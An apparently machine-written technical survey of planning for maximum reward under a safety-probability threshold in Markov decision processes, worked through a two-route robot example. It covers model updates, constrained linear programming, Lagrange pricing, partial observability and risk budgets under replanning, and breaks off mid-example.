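# Planning for reward above a safety threshold when the model is updated during operation

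## The planning problem and what a model update changes

Many autonomous agents, from delivery robots to planetary rovers, choose actions by planning with a model of their surroundings. The model lists the situations the agent can be in and gives the probability of each possible result of each action. The agent looks for the plan with the highest reward, but its designers usually also want it to avoid certain situations, such as a fall or a collision. Few useful tasks are completely safe, so designers often set a safety threshold, such as a 95% chance of finishing without an accident. The agent must then find the plan with the highest reward among those that meet the threshold.

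This problem gets harder when the model changes while the agent is operating. New data may come in, the floor may get wet, or an unforeseen hazard may appear. The agent may then be halfway through a plan that had a 97% chance of safety under the old model but has only a 90% chance under the new one.

### The model, the policy and the reward

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which came out of operations research in the 1950s. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent's transition model is its current estimate of the next-state probabilities.

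A small example is enough for most of what follows. A robot carries things across a building and picks one of two routes on each trip. The shortcut gives a reward of 10, but the robot falls with probability p. The detour gives a reward of 4 with no chance of a fall. Of the three states (waiting, arrived and fallen), only fallen is unsafe. The number p determines the whole transition model. The robot receives the reward when it chooses the route, so a fall does not take the 10 away. This keeps reward and safety separate, so on a single trip a robot that maximized only reward would take the shortcut even at p = 0.9.

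A policy is a rule for picking actions. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a map from the present state to a probability for each action, so a policy can choose at random. Other writers let these probabilities depend on the whole history. The horizon is the number of steps that count, which for the robot could be the steps in one trip or in a full day of trips. The expected reward of a policy is the total reward over the horizon, averaged over all possible outcomes. If the robot chooses between the routes by tossing a fair coin, its expected reward on one trip is 7, although no single trip gives a reward of 7. Many papers also use a discount factor, a number γ just below 1, and multiply the reward at step h by γ to the power h, so that later rewards count for less.

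### Three ways to require safety

Wachi and colleagues list seven common ways to write a safety requirement for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. Three of them are enough for this section.

A limit on **expected cost** attaches a cost to each step, much like a second reward, and keeps the average total below some limit d:

E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_H] ≤ d

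The cost can be wear on a joint or time spent over the speed limit. An MDP with one or more limits on such costs is called a constrained MDP. Wachi and colleagues attribute its popularity partly to the fact that the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so the same algorithms can handle both.

A **minimum safety probability** concerns the run as a whole. The safety probability is the chance that the agent avoids every unsafe state from the first step to the last:

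P(every state in the run is safe) ≥ 1 − δ

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy that meets this condition (1 − δ)-safe. The safety threshold is 1 − δ, and risk is one minus the safety probability. The robot's threshold is 0.95, so its risk can be at most 0.05.

A **hard rule** allows no unsafe states, so in a probabilistic model the safety probability must be exactly 1. *Saute RL* (2022), which presents a method for enforcing cost limits with probability 1, treats this as a much stronger requirement than one that holds on average. Meeting it usually reduces reward, as Wachi and colleagues note. Under a hard rule, the robot could use the shortcut only if p were zero.

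An expected-cost limit is weaker than a requirement on the safety probability, and treating them as nearly the same can go badly wrong. Suppose a patrol robot makes runs of 20 steps, and its designers require that on average at least 95% of the steps be safe. A policy that takes the robot through a forbidden area for exactly one step in every run meets this requirement, since 19 of the 20 steps are safe, but its safety probability is zero because every run includes a violation. Chen and colleagues make the general point that an expected-cost limit can accept a violation in every run as long as the total amount stays under the limit. They consider such limits often unsuitable for safety-critical uses like driving, where one collision is already too many. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) points out that a bound on the average is necessary but not sufficient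 for a high safety probability.

The problem in the patrol case is that the limit is too loose. Suppose the designers cap the expected number of unsafe steps at 0.05 per run instead of 1. Any run that goes wrong contains at least one unsafe step, so the chance of a bad run cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, which is now at most 0.05. Wachi and colleagues prove this with Boole's inequality (the chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their chances). In the 20-step patrol, at least 99.75% of steps must then be safe on average.

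A designer with software for expected costs can still secure a safety probability by tightly capping the expected number of unsafe steps, but the cap excludes some policies that meet the probability requirement. For example, a policy that is completely safe in 96% of runs and spends all 20 steps in the forbidden area in the other 4% meets the 0.95 threshold, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.8, sixteen times the cap. Chen and colleagues show that, for a run of T + 1 steps, the best policy under the probability requirement earns at most λδT/(T + 1) more reward than the best policy under the cap, where λ measures how hard the cap is to satisfy. The bound assumes that the agent can represent any policy, and λ itself changes with δ.

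Discounting weakens the link a little further, because a violation late in the run adds less to the total cost. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, and found that a discount factor below 1, together with a smoothed cost, worked better in practice. By their formula, with 20 steps, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, discounting lowers the guaranteed safety probability from 0.95 to just under 0.945. A designer can restore the original guarantee by tightening the limit.

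In the example of the robot with two routes, if a fall ends the run and incurs a single cost of 1, the expected cost equals the risk of a fall, so the two requirements are equivalent. This equivalence doesn't carry over to tasks where an agent can be unsafe for a while and then recover.

### What an update can change

A model update is any revision of the transition model, or of its states and hazards, while the agent operates. The term covers three different kinds of event.

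**A better estimate of an unchanged world.** RMAX, a learning algorithm by Brafman and Tennenholtz, is a clean case. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, summarise how it works. The agent starts with a made-up model in which every untried action leads to the highest possible reward. Once it has tried an action in some state often enough, it replaces the made-up probabilities with the frequencies it has observed, computes a new best policy and carries on. (Assuming the best about untried actions is a good way to learn fast and a poor way to behave near a stairwell.)

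In the robot example, suppose 100 test trips by the shortcut produce 2 falls, so the estimate of p is 0.02. Another 100 trips produce 10 more falls, and the estimate rises to 12 in 200, or 0.06. The safety probability of a plan that takes the shortcut once drops from 0.98 under the old model to 0.94 under the new one, which is below the threshold. The building has not changed, so the plan was just as dangerous when the robot adopted it, and more test trips would have shown this earlier.

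**The world itself can change.** The true p changes when, for example, someone waxes the floor or a wheel wears down. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that meets new terrain and weather while its parts slowly degrade. In the paper's formal model, the transition probabilities, rewards, costs and even cost limits depend on the current conditions, and the agent must respect the limits for earlier conditions as well as current ones. One test environment is a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, which must stay under about 3.2 metres per second. Every million steps, it loses its front or back leg or regains the lost one.

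More data does not help in the same way after such a change, since the robot may learn little about a wet floor from a hundred trips over a dry one. Much then depends on whether the agent knows that a change has happened. *NS-Gym* (2025), a simulation toolkit for changing environments, sorts earlier work partly by whether the agent is notified of a change. In one well-known formulation, the agent always knows the current probabilities but not how they will change. *Act as You Learn* (2024) assumes that the agent learns that something has changed, perhaps from an anomaly detector, but not what. Coursey and colleagues also assume that the agent knows when conditions switch, and they state that their results therefore do not reflect the quality of the detection. An unannounced change is more dangerous because the agent keeps relying on a calculation that no longer applies.

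**A change of structure.** Sometimes the model lacks a state, a hazard or an outcome. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) lets dynamics, costs and goals change over time but keeps the set of states fixed. Halpern and colleagues drop that restriction. Their decision maker starts with only some of the states and actions, and has a special "explore" action that may reveal more actions. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) makes the same distinction between refining known states and adding unforeseen ones. Its agent learns what is missing from an expert's advice.

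Unknown states can be dangerous when an agent has to stay above a safety threshold. If the new state is the bottom of a stairwell, the accident has already happened by the time the robot discovers it. Halpern and colleagues remark that unknown states cause no major problems, since an agent that lands in one can apply standard methods from there, but this holds only when the sole aim is to learn to collect reward. Adjusting p does not help either, because the model can't account for hazards it doesn't include. If forklifts cross the detour and the robot's model has no forklifts, it gives a collision zero probability and wrongly treats the route as safe. The safety rules can also have gaps. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that designers may leave a constraint incomplete, and that later shifts can invalidate what an agent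 has learned about which actions are safe.

The boundaries between these cases are not sharp. A wet floor counts as a change in the world if the designer models it as a new value of p, or as a change of structure if the designer adds a new state called "wet floor".

### What a guarantee covers

Suppose the robot's software reports a safety probability of 0.96. To interpret that number, we need to know which part of the robot's behaviour it covers and whether it applies to the model or to the real building.

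A plan-level guarantee covers one plan, from the present state to the end of the horizon, assuming the agent carries it out. A run-level guarantee covers what the agent actually does from start to finish, including every model update and change of plan. A plan-level guarantee can hold without a run-level one, because an agent that replans often may never complete any of the plans whose safety it calculated. In *Dual-Frontier* (2026), on when an agent can trust its world model, the certificate for a pair of policies applies to a complete continuation specified in advance and does not depend on the agent following a short imagined plan. For the robot, the threshold of 0.95 is much stricter if it applies to the whole day than if it applies to each trip, since small chances of a fall accumulate.

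Learning algorithms introduce a second probability, which is easy to confuse with the first. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, that every policy the agent selects while learning keeps its expected cost within a limit. This probability reflects randomness in the data and the sampled models. The paper states that a particular run may still exceed the limit. With δ = 0.05, the designers can be 90% confident that every policy's expected cost is within the limit, but the guarantee does not tell them what share of runs will avoid a violation.

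A safety probability computed from a model may also not hold in the real world. Probabilistic model checking is a family of automatic methods for computing quantities such as the chance that a system reaches a bad state. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) describes it as establishing whether a property holds in a probabilistic model of the system. If p is 0.02 in the model but 0.08 on the real floor, 0.98 is the correct probability of a safe trip in the model, but the robot's actual probability is 0.92.

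One way to narrow the gap is to plan against a set of models and rely only on the worst result. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) shows that this worst-case result is a lower bound on the planner's true expected performance, provided that the set contains the true model. New data can make that condition more credible, but if the real environment has forklifts and every model in the set lacks them, the set does not contain the true model, however wide it is.

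Planning for reward widens the gap more than random error would. The planner searches for the highest-reward plan that passes the safety check, so it is likely to pick a dangerous route that the model wrongly rates as safe if that route has a high reward. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a warehouse agent that has trained mostly in the main corridor and then finds a rarely used shortcut with a high reward. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the agent has never met the forklift traffic there. Delgrange proposes that a verifier mark such a route as uncertified, and reject risky policy updates when traffic shifts and the safety margin shrinks. This is a research agenda without a working system, but it sensibly requires the agent to have evidence about the shortcut before counting it as safe.

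## One known model: constrained planning from the 1960s

Planning above a safety threshold has been a solved problem since the 1960s if the transition model is exactly right and never changes, and if the agent can see which state it is in.

Researchers at the time had two ways to solve an ordinary MDP. Dynamic programming works backwards from the end of the run and stores, for each state, the best reward still available from there. Linear programming maximises a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to limits on other weighted sums of the same unknowns. Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces the use of linear programming for MDPs to papers published in 1960 by d'Epenoux, de Ghellinck and Manne.

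Linear programming handles a safety limit more easily than dynamic programming does. The limit applies to the whole run, so the right action in one state depends on how much risk the policy takes in the others, and one number per state is no longer enough to choose it. Derman and Klein (1965), in *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models*, showed that finite-horizon problems can be written as a linear programme, which can include many side constraints that would be hard to handle with dynamic programming. Kallenberg regards a chapter of Derman's 1970 textbook as the starting point for the study of MDPs with constraints. Altman (1999) later developed the theory in a book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

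### Solving for visits instead of actions

The linear programme does not search for action probabilities directly. Its unknowns are x(s,a), the expected number of times during a run that the agent is in state s and takes action a, with later visits discounted by γ if the problem uses discounting. Researchers call these numbers state-action frequencies, or an occupancy measure. The programme is:

maximise Σ r(s,a) x(s,a), summed over all states and actions

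subject to

Σ_a x(s′,a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s,a) x(s,a), for every state s′

Σ_{s,a} c(s,a) x(s,a) ≤ d

x(s,a) ≥ 0

Here μ(s′) is the probability that the run starts in s′, c(s,a) is the expected cost of taking action a in state s, and d is the limit. The first constraint, a flow condition, requires the visits to each state to equal the runs that start there plus the arrivals from other states. Without it, the solution could include visits to a rewarding state that the robot cannot reach. The second constraint is the safety limit, and each further limit adds another constraint of the same form. The course notes *Linear programming formulation* set up the same kind of programme for an agent that minimises one cost under a limit on another. To turn a solution into a policy, the planner divides x(s,a) by the total of x over all actions in s, which gives the probability of taking action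 a there.

On a single trip, the robot has a choice only in the waiting state, so the flow condition reduces to x_shortcut + x_detour = 1. If p = 0.10, the safety limit is 0.10 × x_shortcut ≤ 0.05. The reward is 10 × x_shortcut + 4 × x_detour, which equals 4 + 6 × x_shortcut, so the robot should use the shortcut as often as the limit allows. This gives x_shortcut = 0.5, which means the robot chooses each route with equal probability and earns 7 on average.

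The flow condition matters more over several trips. Suppose the robot makes two trips a day, a fall ends the day, and the risk limit of 0.05 covers both trips. The expected number of shortcuts over the day can then be at most 0.5, but the expected reward depends on when the robot takes them. If it tosses the coin on the first trip and takes the detour on the second, it has a 5% chance of missing the second trip, and its expected reward is 7 + 0.95 × 4 = 10.8. If it takes the detour first and tosses the coin on the second trip, its expected reward is 4 + 7 = 11. The linear programme finds the second plan without a special rule about timing, as long as the state includes which trip the robot is on.

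Adding information to the state can also make the expected cost equal the risk for agents that can recover from an unsafe step. The designers can add a flag that records whether the run has already included an unsafe step, and assign a cost of 1 only when the flag first changes. This at most doubles the number of states, but it also removes any incentive for the policy to avoid further violations after the first.

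### The price of safety

Another way to handle the limit is to charge for risk. The planner picks a number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and maximises

reward − λ × (risk − 0.05)

For a fixed λ this is an ordinary MDP in which each unit of risk subtracts λ units of reward, so dynamic programming works again. With p = 0.10, the shortcut is worth 10 − 0.10λ to the robot and the detour is worth 4. The two are equal at λ = 60, which is the rate at which reward trades off against risk in this problem. If the designers raised the risk limit by one percentage point, from 0.05 to 0.06, the robot could take the shortcut with probability 0.6, and its expected reward would rise by 0.6 to 7.6.

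The best penalised value at λ = 60 is 4 + 60 × 0.05 = 7, the same as the linear programme's answer, and every other λ gives a higher value. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) gives conditions under which the two approaches always agree, which is called having no duality gap.

At λ = 59 the best choice is always the shortcut, with a risk of 0.10, and at λ = 61 it is always the detour, with no risk. At λ = 60 the two routes are equally good, so λ alone does not determine the policy, and the safety limit must be used to set how often the robot takes each route.

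This is also why the best policy may have to choose at random. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) sets out the theorem that, in an MDP without constraints, a single deterministic policy is optimal from every starting point. The theorem doesn't hold with constraints. The robot has only two deterministic policies for one trip. Always taking the shortcut breaks the limit, and always taking the detour earns 4, which is 3 less than the best random policy earns.

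On a graph of reward against risk, each deterministic policy is a point, and mixtures of policies fill in the area between the points. The risk limit cuts this area along a straight line, and the highest point on the cut lies on an edge between two corners, so an agent with one limit needs to mix at most two deterministic policies. *Optimal policies for constrained average‐cost Markov decision processes* (2011) proves more generally that, for long-run average costs under m constraints, some optimal policy mixes at most m + 1 deterministic ones. For total costs over an endless run, *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Dufour and Piunovskiy, 2013) shows under technical conditions that if the linear programme has an optimal solution, a policy that randomises in each state with fixed probabilities achieves it.

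Kallenberg notes that constrained MDPs generally have no policy that is best from every starting state, which is why the programme includes μ.

### What happens when p is wrong

The robot's policy uses the whole risk limit, so even a slight underestimate of p puts the robot over it. If p is really 0.20 and the robot still takes the shortcut half the time, its risk is 0.10, twice the limit. The correct policy would take the shortcut with probability 0.25 and earn 5.5. In general, the real risk is 0.05 times the true p divided by the assumed p.

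One might hope that a fixed price would adjust the policy automatically, because a robot that pays 60 per unit of risk will avoid a more dangerous shortcut. At p = 0.20 it does, and the robot always takes the detour. But suppose the floor gets safer and p falls to 0.06. The shortcut is now worth 10 − 3.6 = 6.4 after the charge, which beats the detour, so the robot takes the shortcut every time. Its risk is 0.06, above the limit, even though the building has become less dangerous. The correct price has risen to 100, and the correct policy takes the shortcut five times in six. Both the price and the policy have to be recalculated after an update, including one that brings good news. (Learning algorithms that adjust λ as they go come later, with the work from 2012.)

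### Checking several requirements at once

Computer scientists reached the same problem through program verification. Probabilistic model checking can determine whether every strategy in an MDP meets a requirement, while strategy synthesis searches for one that does.

*Symblicit algorithms for optimal strategy synthesis in monotonic Markov decision processes* (Bohy, Bruyère and Raskin, 2014) describes two main families of algorithms for a single objective. Value iteration gives each state a number and repeatedly updates it from the numbers of its successors. It is easy to program but may only approach the answer. Strategy iteration starts with any strategy and improves it state by state. It usually reaches an optimal strategy in a finite number of steps, but often has to solve large systems of equations. The main practical problem for both is the number of states. Explicit tables of states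 often exceed the available memory, and compressed diagrams only reach about 10¹⁰ or 10¹¹ states.

Designers usually have more than one requirement, such as a low chance of a fall and a limit on energy use. Multi-objective model checking looks for a strategy that meets all the requirements, and it can use the linear programme above with one constraint for each. It can also compute a Pareto curve, which shows the best reward available at each level of risk. At p = 0.10, the robot's curve is a straight line from a reward of 4 at zero risk to a reward of 10 at a risk of 0.10. Its slope is 60, which is again the reward given up per unit of risk removed.

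These methods need all the numbers in advance. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) drops part of that requirement. Its robot knows the transition probabilities but learns an action's cost, such as the fuel it uses, only by carrying it out. The robot must therefore rule out unsafe behaviour before it starts exploring.

The method uses a permissive policy, which allows a set of actions in each state instead of picking one. A permissive policy counts as safe only if every ordinary policy that stays within the allowed actions meets the risk limit. The robot can then learn by trial and error among the allowed actions without exceeding the risk limit.

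An agent can't safely explore by combining all the safe policies, because actions from different safe policies can be unsafe together. In one example from Junges and colleagues, the risk limit is 0.3, and the agent chooses between a and b in one state and between c and d in another. Only the combination of a and c is unsafe, with a risk of 0.36. The other three combinations are safe, but between them they use all four actions, so a policy that allows all of those actions also allows a with c. Junges and colleagues show that the number of such forbidden combinations can grow exponentially with the number of states.

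They therefore search for one safe set at a time. For each state and action, a yes-or-no variable records whether the action is allowed, and for each state a number records the highest risk that any allowed choice could produce from there. A constraint solver looks for values that allow at least one action in every state and keep the risk at the starting state within the limit. The robot then learns the best policy inside this set, and the solver excludes that policy and finds another set. This repeats until the cost is low enough, the cost matches a lower bound calculated without the safety limit, or no safe sets remain.

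The results depended heavily on how good that lower bound was. In a grid where the robot had to avoid a randomly moving janitor, the first set contained an optimal policy, with a cost of 88.6, but the algorithm could not confirm this because the lower bound was 84. In another test, an explorer had to stay in contact with its controller over unreliable channels. After three rounds on the smaller map, the best cost had fallen from 113.3 to 57.3, compared with a true optimum of 54.5. The lower bound was still 0.3, because an explorer that never communicates uses very little energy.

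The implementation allows or forbids whole actions, which can reduce the reward. At p = 0.10, it would have to forbid the robot's shortcut because a policy that always took it would be unsafe, and the reward would drop from 7 to 4. Junges and colleagues acknowledge that randomised policies can do better and sketch an extension. They leave unknown transition probabilities to future work, so the safe set is reliable only if the model is accurate. If p is 0.04, the set contains both routes for a single trip. If p then rises to 0.06, the same set contains an unsafe policy, and the robot could not detect this from what it has learned about fuel costs.

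### Guarantees on steady performance

Some requirements concern how steadily a system performs. *Optimising Expectation with Guarantees for Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba and Guha, 2025) gives the example of a power plant that has to average 10 megawatts. The plant could produce 240 megawatts for one hour a day and nothing for the other 23, which is useless to a hospital. Window mean-payoff rules out such behaviour by requiring that, after some point, a short window with a high enough average payoff starts at every moment.

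Gaba and Guha maximise the expected window mean-payoff while guaranteeing a minimum value in one of three ways. A sure guarantee holds for every possible outcome, however unlikely, as if an opponent controlled the chance events. An almost-sure guarantee holds with probability 1. A robot that keeps pushing a sticking door, with a 50% chance of opening it each time, will almost surely get through, but not surely, because it could fail forever. A probabilistic guarantee holds with at least a chosen probability, like the safety threshold.

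For a fixed window length, all three problems have polynomial-time algorithms, provided the running time is measured against the window length itself rather than its number of digits. If the window can have any finite length, the problems are in NP ∩ coNP, which means that both yes and no answers have short proofs, but a fast algorithm may not be available. In both cases, adding the guarantee leaves the problem in the same complexity class as maximising the expected value alone. Deterministic policies with finite memory suffice for the sure and almost-sure versions, although under a sure guarantee the agent may only get arbitrarily close to the best expected value. The probabilistic version can require randomised policies.

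Gaba and Guha's example shows why an agent may need to choose at random. The agent can stay in a loop that is always worth 1, or leave for a gamble that is worth −1 with probability 0.6 and 9 with probability 0.4. It must end up with a value of at least 0 with probability 0.5 or more, and its expected value must be at least 2. Staying fails the second requirement. Leaving has an expected value of 3 but fails the first. If the agent stays with probability q, its chance of a non-negative value is 0.4 + 0.6q and its expected value is 3 − 2q, so any q from 1/6 to 1/2 meets both requirements. Gaba and Guha give 1/3 as the upper end, but their numbers allow 1/2. The agent must also remember its decision, because if it chose again at random each time round the loop, it would eventually leave for any q below 1.

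### When the agent cannot see its state

So far the agent has always known which state it is in. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), it receives only observations, and several states can look the same. The robot may know it is in a corridor but not which one. The agent can keep a belief, which is a probability for each state, and update it after every action and observation. An MDP over beliefs has infinitely many states, so the linear programme above would have infinitely many unknowns.

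For an endless run, no algorithm can always decide whether a POMDP has a policy whose safety probability exceeds a given threshold. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved the underlying result in 1999. They started from machines that read a string of symbols and change state at random. No algorithm can always decide whether such a machine accepts some string with more than a given probability. An agent whose observations give it no information has a similar problem, since it has to find a good sequence of actions in advance.

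Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* that if any policy beats the threshold, then so does some finite-state controller, a machine that picks actions using a limited memory. A computer could therefore list all the controllers in order of size and check them one by one. This search will find a controller that beats the threshold if one exists. Otherwise it never ends, and no general rule gives a size at which it can stop. The problem is decidable when the number of steps is fixed.

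CPLUS does not aim to solve every case. A sampling planner simulates possible futures and suggests an action for each history of observations. A learning algorithm generalises from these suggestions to a finite-state controller. A model checker then computes the controller's exact safety probability in the model, which takes only polynomial time because the controller leaves no choices open. If the probability is too low, the checker returns a set of unsafe runs, and the algorithm searches them for a point where the controller's action differs from the planner's suggestion.

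In a small example, a robot on a grid can see only the colour of its cell, each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and the safety threshold is 0.7. The first controller always moves right, and the checker finds a probability of about 0.66 that four successful moves take the robot off the grid. The second controller moves right three times and then goes up and down between two safe cells. Its safety probability is at least 0.729, so the method accepts it.

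The experimental results were mixed. One task required a robot to go right 50 times and then down. CPLUS found a controller with 53 memory states in about 139 seconds, while PAYNT, a tool that searches through controllers of increasing size, found none in 600 seconds. The model checker Storm solved the same task on its own in about a second. On random 20-by-20 grids with a threshold of 0.5, CPLUS failed in all five cases and PAYNT succeeded in four. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend using several tools together. CPLUS stops at the first controller that passes the safety check, so it does not search for the safe controller with the highest reward.

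### How much a small error in the model matters

If the model is only slightly wrong, the error in the safety probability can be bounded. Let P be the true model and Q the agent's model, with the same states. For each state and action, each model has a row of next-state probabilities. Suppose the L1 distance between the two rows, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, is never more than η. For the robot's shortcut, changing p from 0.10 to 0.11 also changes the chance of arriving from 0.90 to 0.89, so the distance is 0.02.

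Take any policy, and let V_k(s) be its probability of staying safe for the next k steps from state s under P, and W_k(s) the same probability under Q. Let e_k be the largest difference between them in any state. With no steps left, both are 1 in a safe state and 0 in an unsafe one, so e₀ = 0. For a safe state s and an action a, the difference with k steps left is

Σ P(s′|s,a) [V_{k−1}(s′) − W_{k−1}(s′)] + Σ [P(s′|s,a) − Q(s′|s,a)] W_{k−1}(s′)

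with both sums over the next state s′. The first sum is an average of earlier differences, so its size is at most e_{k−1}. The second is the new error from this step. The entries of each row add up to 1, so the positive differences between the rows add up to the same amount as the negative ones, at most η/2 each. Since W_{k−1} lies between 0 and 1, the second sum can't be larger than η/2 in either direction. Averaging over the policy's choice of action doesn't change this, and so

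e_k ≤ e_{k−1} + η/2, which gives e_T ≤ Tη/2

The safety probability over T steps is therefore off by at most Tη/2. The bound holds for every policy, including one the planner chose because the model's errors made it look better than it was.

With T = 10 and η = 0.02, the error bound is 0.10. A plan with a calculated safety probability of 0.97 could have a true probability of 0.87. Even a plan that is completely safe in the model is only guaranteed a true probability of 0.90, so the bound cannot certify any plan at a threshold of 0.95. The actual error can come close to the bound. If the model rates ten steps as perfectly safe and each one really has a 1% chance of an accident, the true safety probability is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. The bound becomes useless over long runs, since at T = 100 it already allows an error of 1.

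Certifying the 0.97 plan at 0.95 over ten steps would require η to be at most 0.004. After 12 falls in 200 trips, the standard error of the robot's estimate of p is about 0.017, which corresponds to an L1 distance of about 0.034. Reducing that distance to 0.02 would take about 560 trips, and reducing it to 0.004 would take about 14,000. These figures are for a single row of the model and assume that the floor doesn't change.

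A planner can allow for the error by requiring a calculated safety probability of at least 0.95 + Tη/2, when that is below 1. This treats every row as equally unreliable, although the robot's estimates may be much more reliable for the detour than for the shortcut. The robust methods of the 2000s plan against an uncertainty set, which can give each row its own margin of error.

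## Replanning and the risk budget: a problem identified in the 1990s

If a planner solves the constrained problem again after each model update, the run as a whole can be far more dangerous than the safety threshold allows, even though each new plan meets the threshold under the current model. Replanning can lead to this even if the model never changes and every calculation is correct.

### Twenty trips under one limit

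Suppose the robot makes twenty trips a day with p = 0.10, and a fall ends the day. Its software plans one trip at a time and applies the risk limit of 0.05 to each plan. The robot therefore tosses a fair coin before every trip and takes the shortcut on heads, so each plan has a safety probability of exactly 0.95. The chance of getting through the day without a fall is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so the total risk is about 0.64. If the designers meant 0.05 as a limit for the day, the risk is almost thirteen times that limit.

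They could divide the daily limit by the number of trips. Each trip then has a risk limit of 0.0025, and by Boole's inequality the risk for the day can't exceed 0.05. The robot takes the shortcut with probability 0.025, and its expected reward per trip drops from 7 to 4 + 6 × 0.025 = 4.15. Its expected reward for the day is about 81.1, allowing for the chance that a fall cuts the day short, compared with 80 if it always took the detour.

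The best plan for the whole day, as in the example with two trips, saves the coin toss for the last trip instead of dividing the risk limit equally among the trips. This plan earns 19 × 4 + 7 = 83 at a risk of 0.05. But suppose the day has no fixed end, and after every trip the software replans for the next twenty. Every new plan puts the coin toss on its last trip, so the robot never reaches that trip and always takes the detour. Replanning can therefore leave the risk limit unused as well as exceed it.

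### Haviv's example

Dynamic programming depends on Bellman's principle of optimality: if a plan is the best one from the start, the rest of it is also the best plan from any state the agent reaches. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) shows that the only optimal policy of a constrained MDP can violate this principle.

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, discuss his example. An agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average over the long run. With probability 0.5, it enters a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever it does. Otherwise it reaches a state y and chooses between two actions. Action a earns $10 a step. Action b earns $20 a step, but the agent then spends 10% of its time in bad states. At the start, the expected average under b is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5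 × 10% = 15%, which is over the limit, so the agent has to plan on a. If it replans at y with the same 12.5% limit, b looks acceptable and earns twice as much. The agent therefore switches to b, and its average measured from the start exceeds the limit.

According to Chong and colleagues, the agent should not use the same limit at y. The unlucky half of the runs accounts for 0.10 of the 0.125, leaving 0.025 for the other half, which is a limit of 0.05 within that half. Under this limit, a is still the best choice at y, and a modified form of Bellman's principle holds.

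Haviv found b the more intuitive choice at y and blamed the form of the constraint. He preferred a limit on each individual run. Chong and colleagues accept that he has a point, since an agent at y knows it has escaped the bad region, yet the time it might have spent there still restricts it. They recommend constraining only what the agent can control. The right choice depends on what the designers have promised. If they promised that a large fleet of agents would average 12.5%, the lucky agents have to make up for the unlucky ones, and a is correct. If they promised something about each agent from its present state onwards, b is fine.

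A drawback of the fleet version is that the adjusted limit can become very loose in unlikely states. Suppose 5% of the robot's runs lead into a certain corridor and all the others are safe. A limit of 0.05 on the risk over the whole run then allows a policy under which the robot falls every time it enters that corridor.

### Carrying the budget from step to step

If the limit has to change along the way, the agent needs a rule for changing it. Piunovskiy and Mao had already used dynamic programming to build optimal policies under constraints in *Constrained Markovian decision processes* (2000). Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, give a rule for a broad class of risk measures. For expected costs it says that an agent in state s with budget b(s) can take action a and hand budgets b(s′) to the possible next states only if

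cost of this step + Σ P(s′ | s,a) b(s′) ≤ b(s)

The budget a step uses plus the expected budget it hands on can't exceed the budget held before the step. For the robot, a fall has a cost of 1 and the fallen state has a budget of zero. If the robot starts the day with 0.05 and uses 0.0025 on the first trip, it has 0.0475 left. It needs a budget only if it is still standing, which has a probability of 0.9975, so it can carry 0.0475/0.9975, or about 0.0476, into the second trip. If it tosses a fair coin on the first trip instead, it uses the whole 0.05 and has to take the detour for the rest of the day.

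The planner then treats the budget as part of the state. "Waiting, trip 7, budget 0.03" and "waiting, trip 7, budget 0" are different states and can have different best actions. For each pair of state and budget, the planner computes the best reward still available by choosing an action together with a budget for each possible next state. If the agent replans from its current state and budget, the rest of its original plan is still optimal. Chow and Pavone call such a policy time consistent. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) points out that whether a policy is time consistent depends on which family of later problems is considered. In Haviv's example, the policy is consistent if the later problem has a limit of 0.05 but not if the limit is 0.125.

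Chow and Pavone also require the budget passed to each next state to be at least as large as the lowest risk achievable from that state. This ensures the agent always has a plan within its budget (control engineers call a property of this kind recursive feasibility). But the lowest achievable risk is calculated from the transition model, so updating the model can raise it above a budget the agent has already fixed.

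Some risk measures produce strange plans even without a model update. In one of Chow and Pavone's examples, the first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal probability and the second stage costs 10, so the total is 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the designers cap the variance below 25, the planner chooses a policy that deliberately incurs an extra cost of 10 in the second stage whenever the first stage cost 0. The total is then always 20 and the variance is zero.

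### The rover and the rocky tunnel

The budget rule limits only the average over the next states, so an agent can still give a large budget to a bad outcome. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) object to this in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. In their example, a rover has to drive through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A earns more but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks damage the wheels, which has a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The expected cost must stay below 5, and the rover has a sensor that is right 80% of the time.

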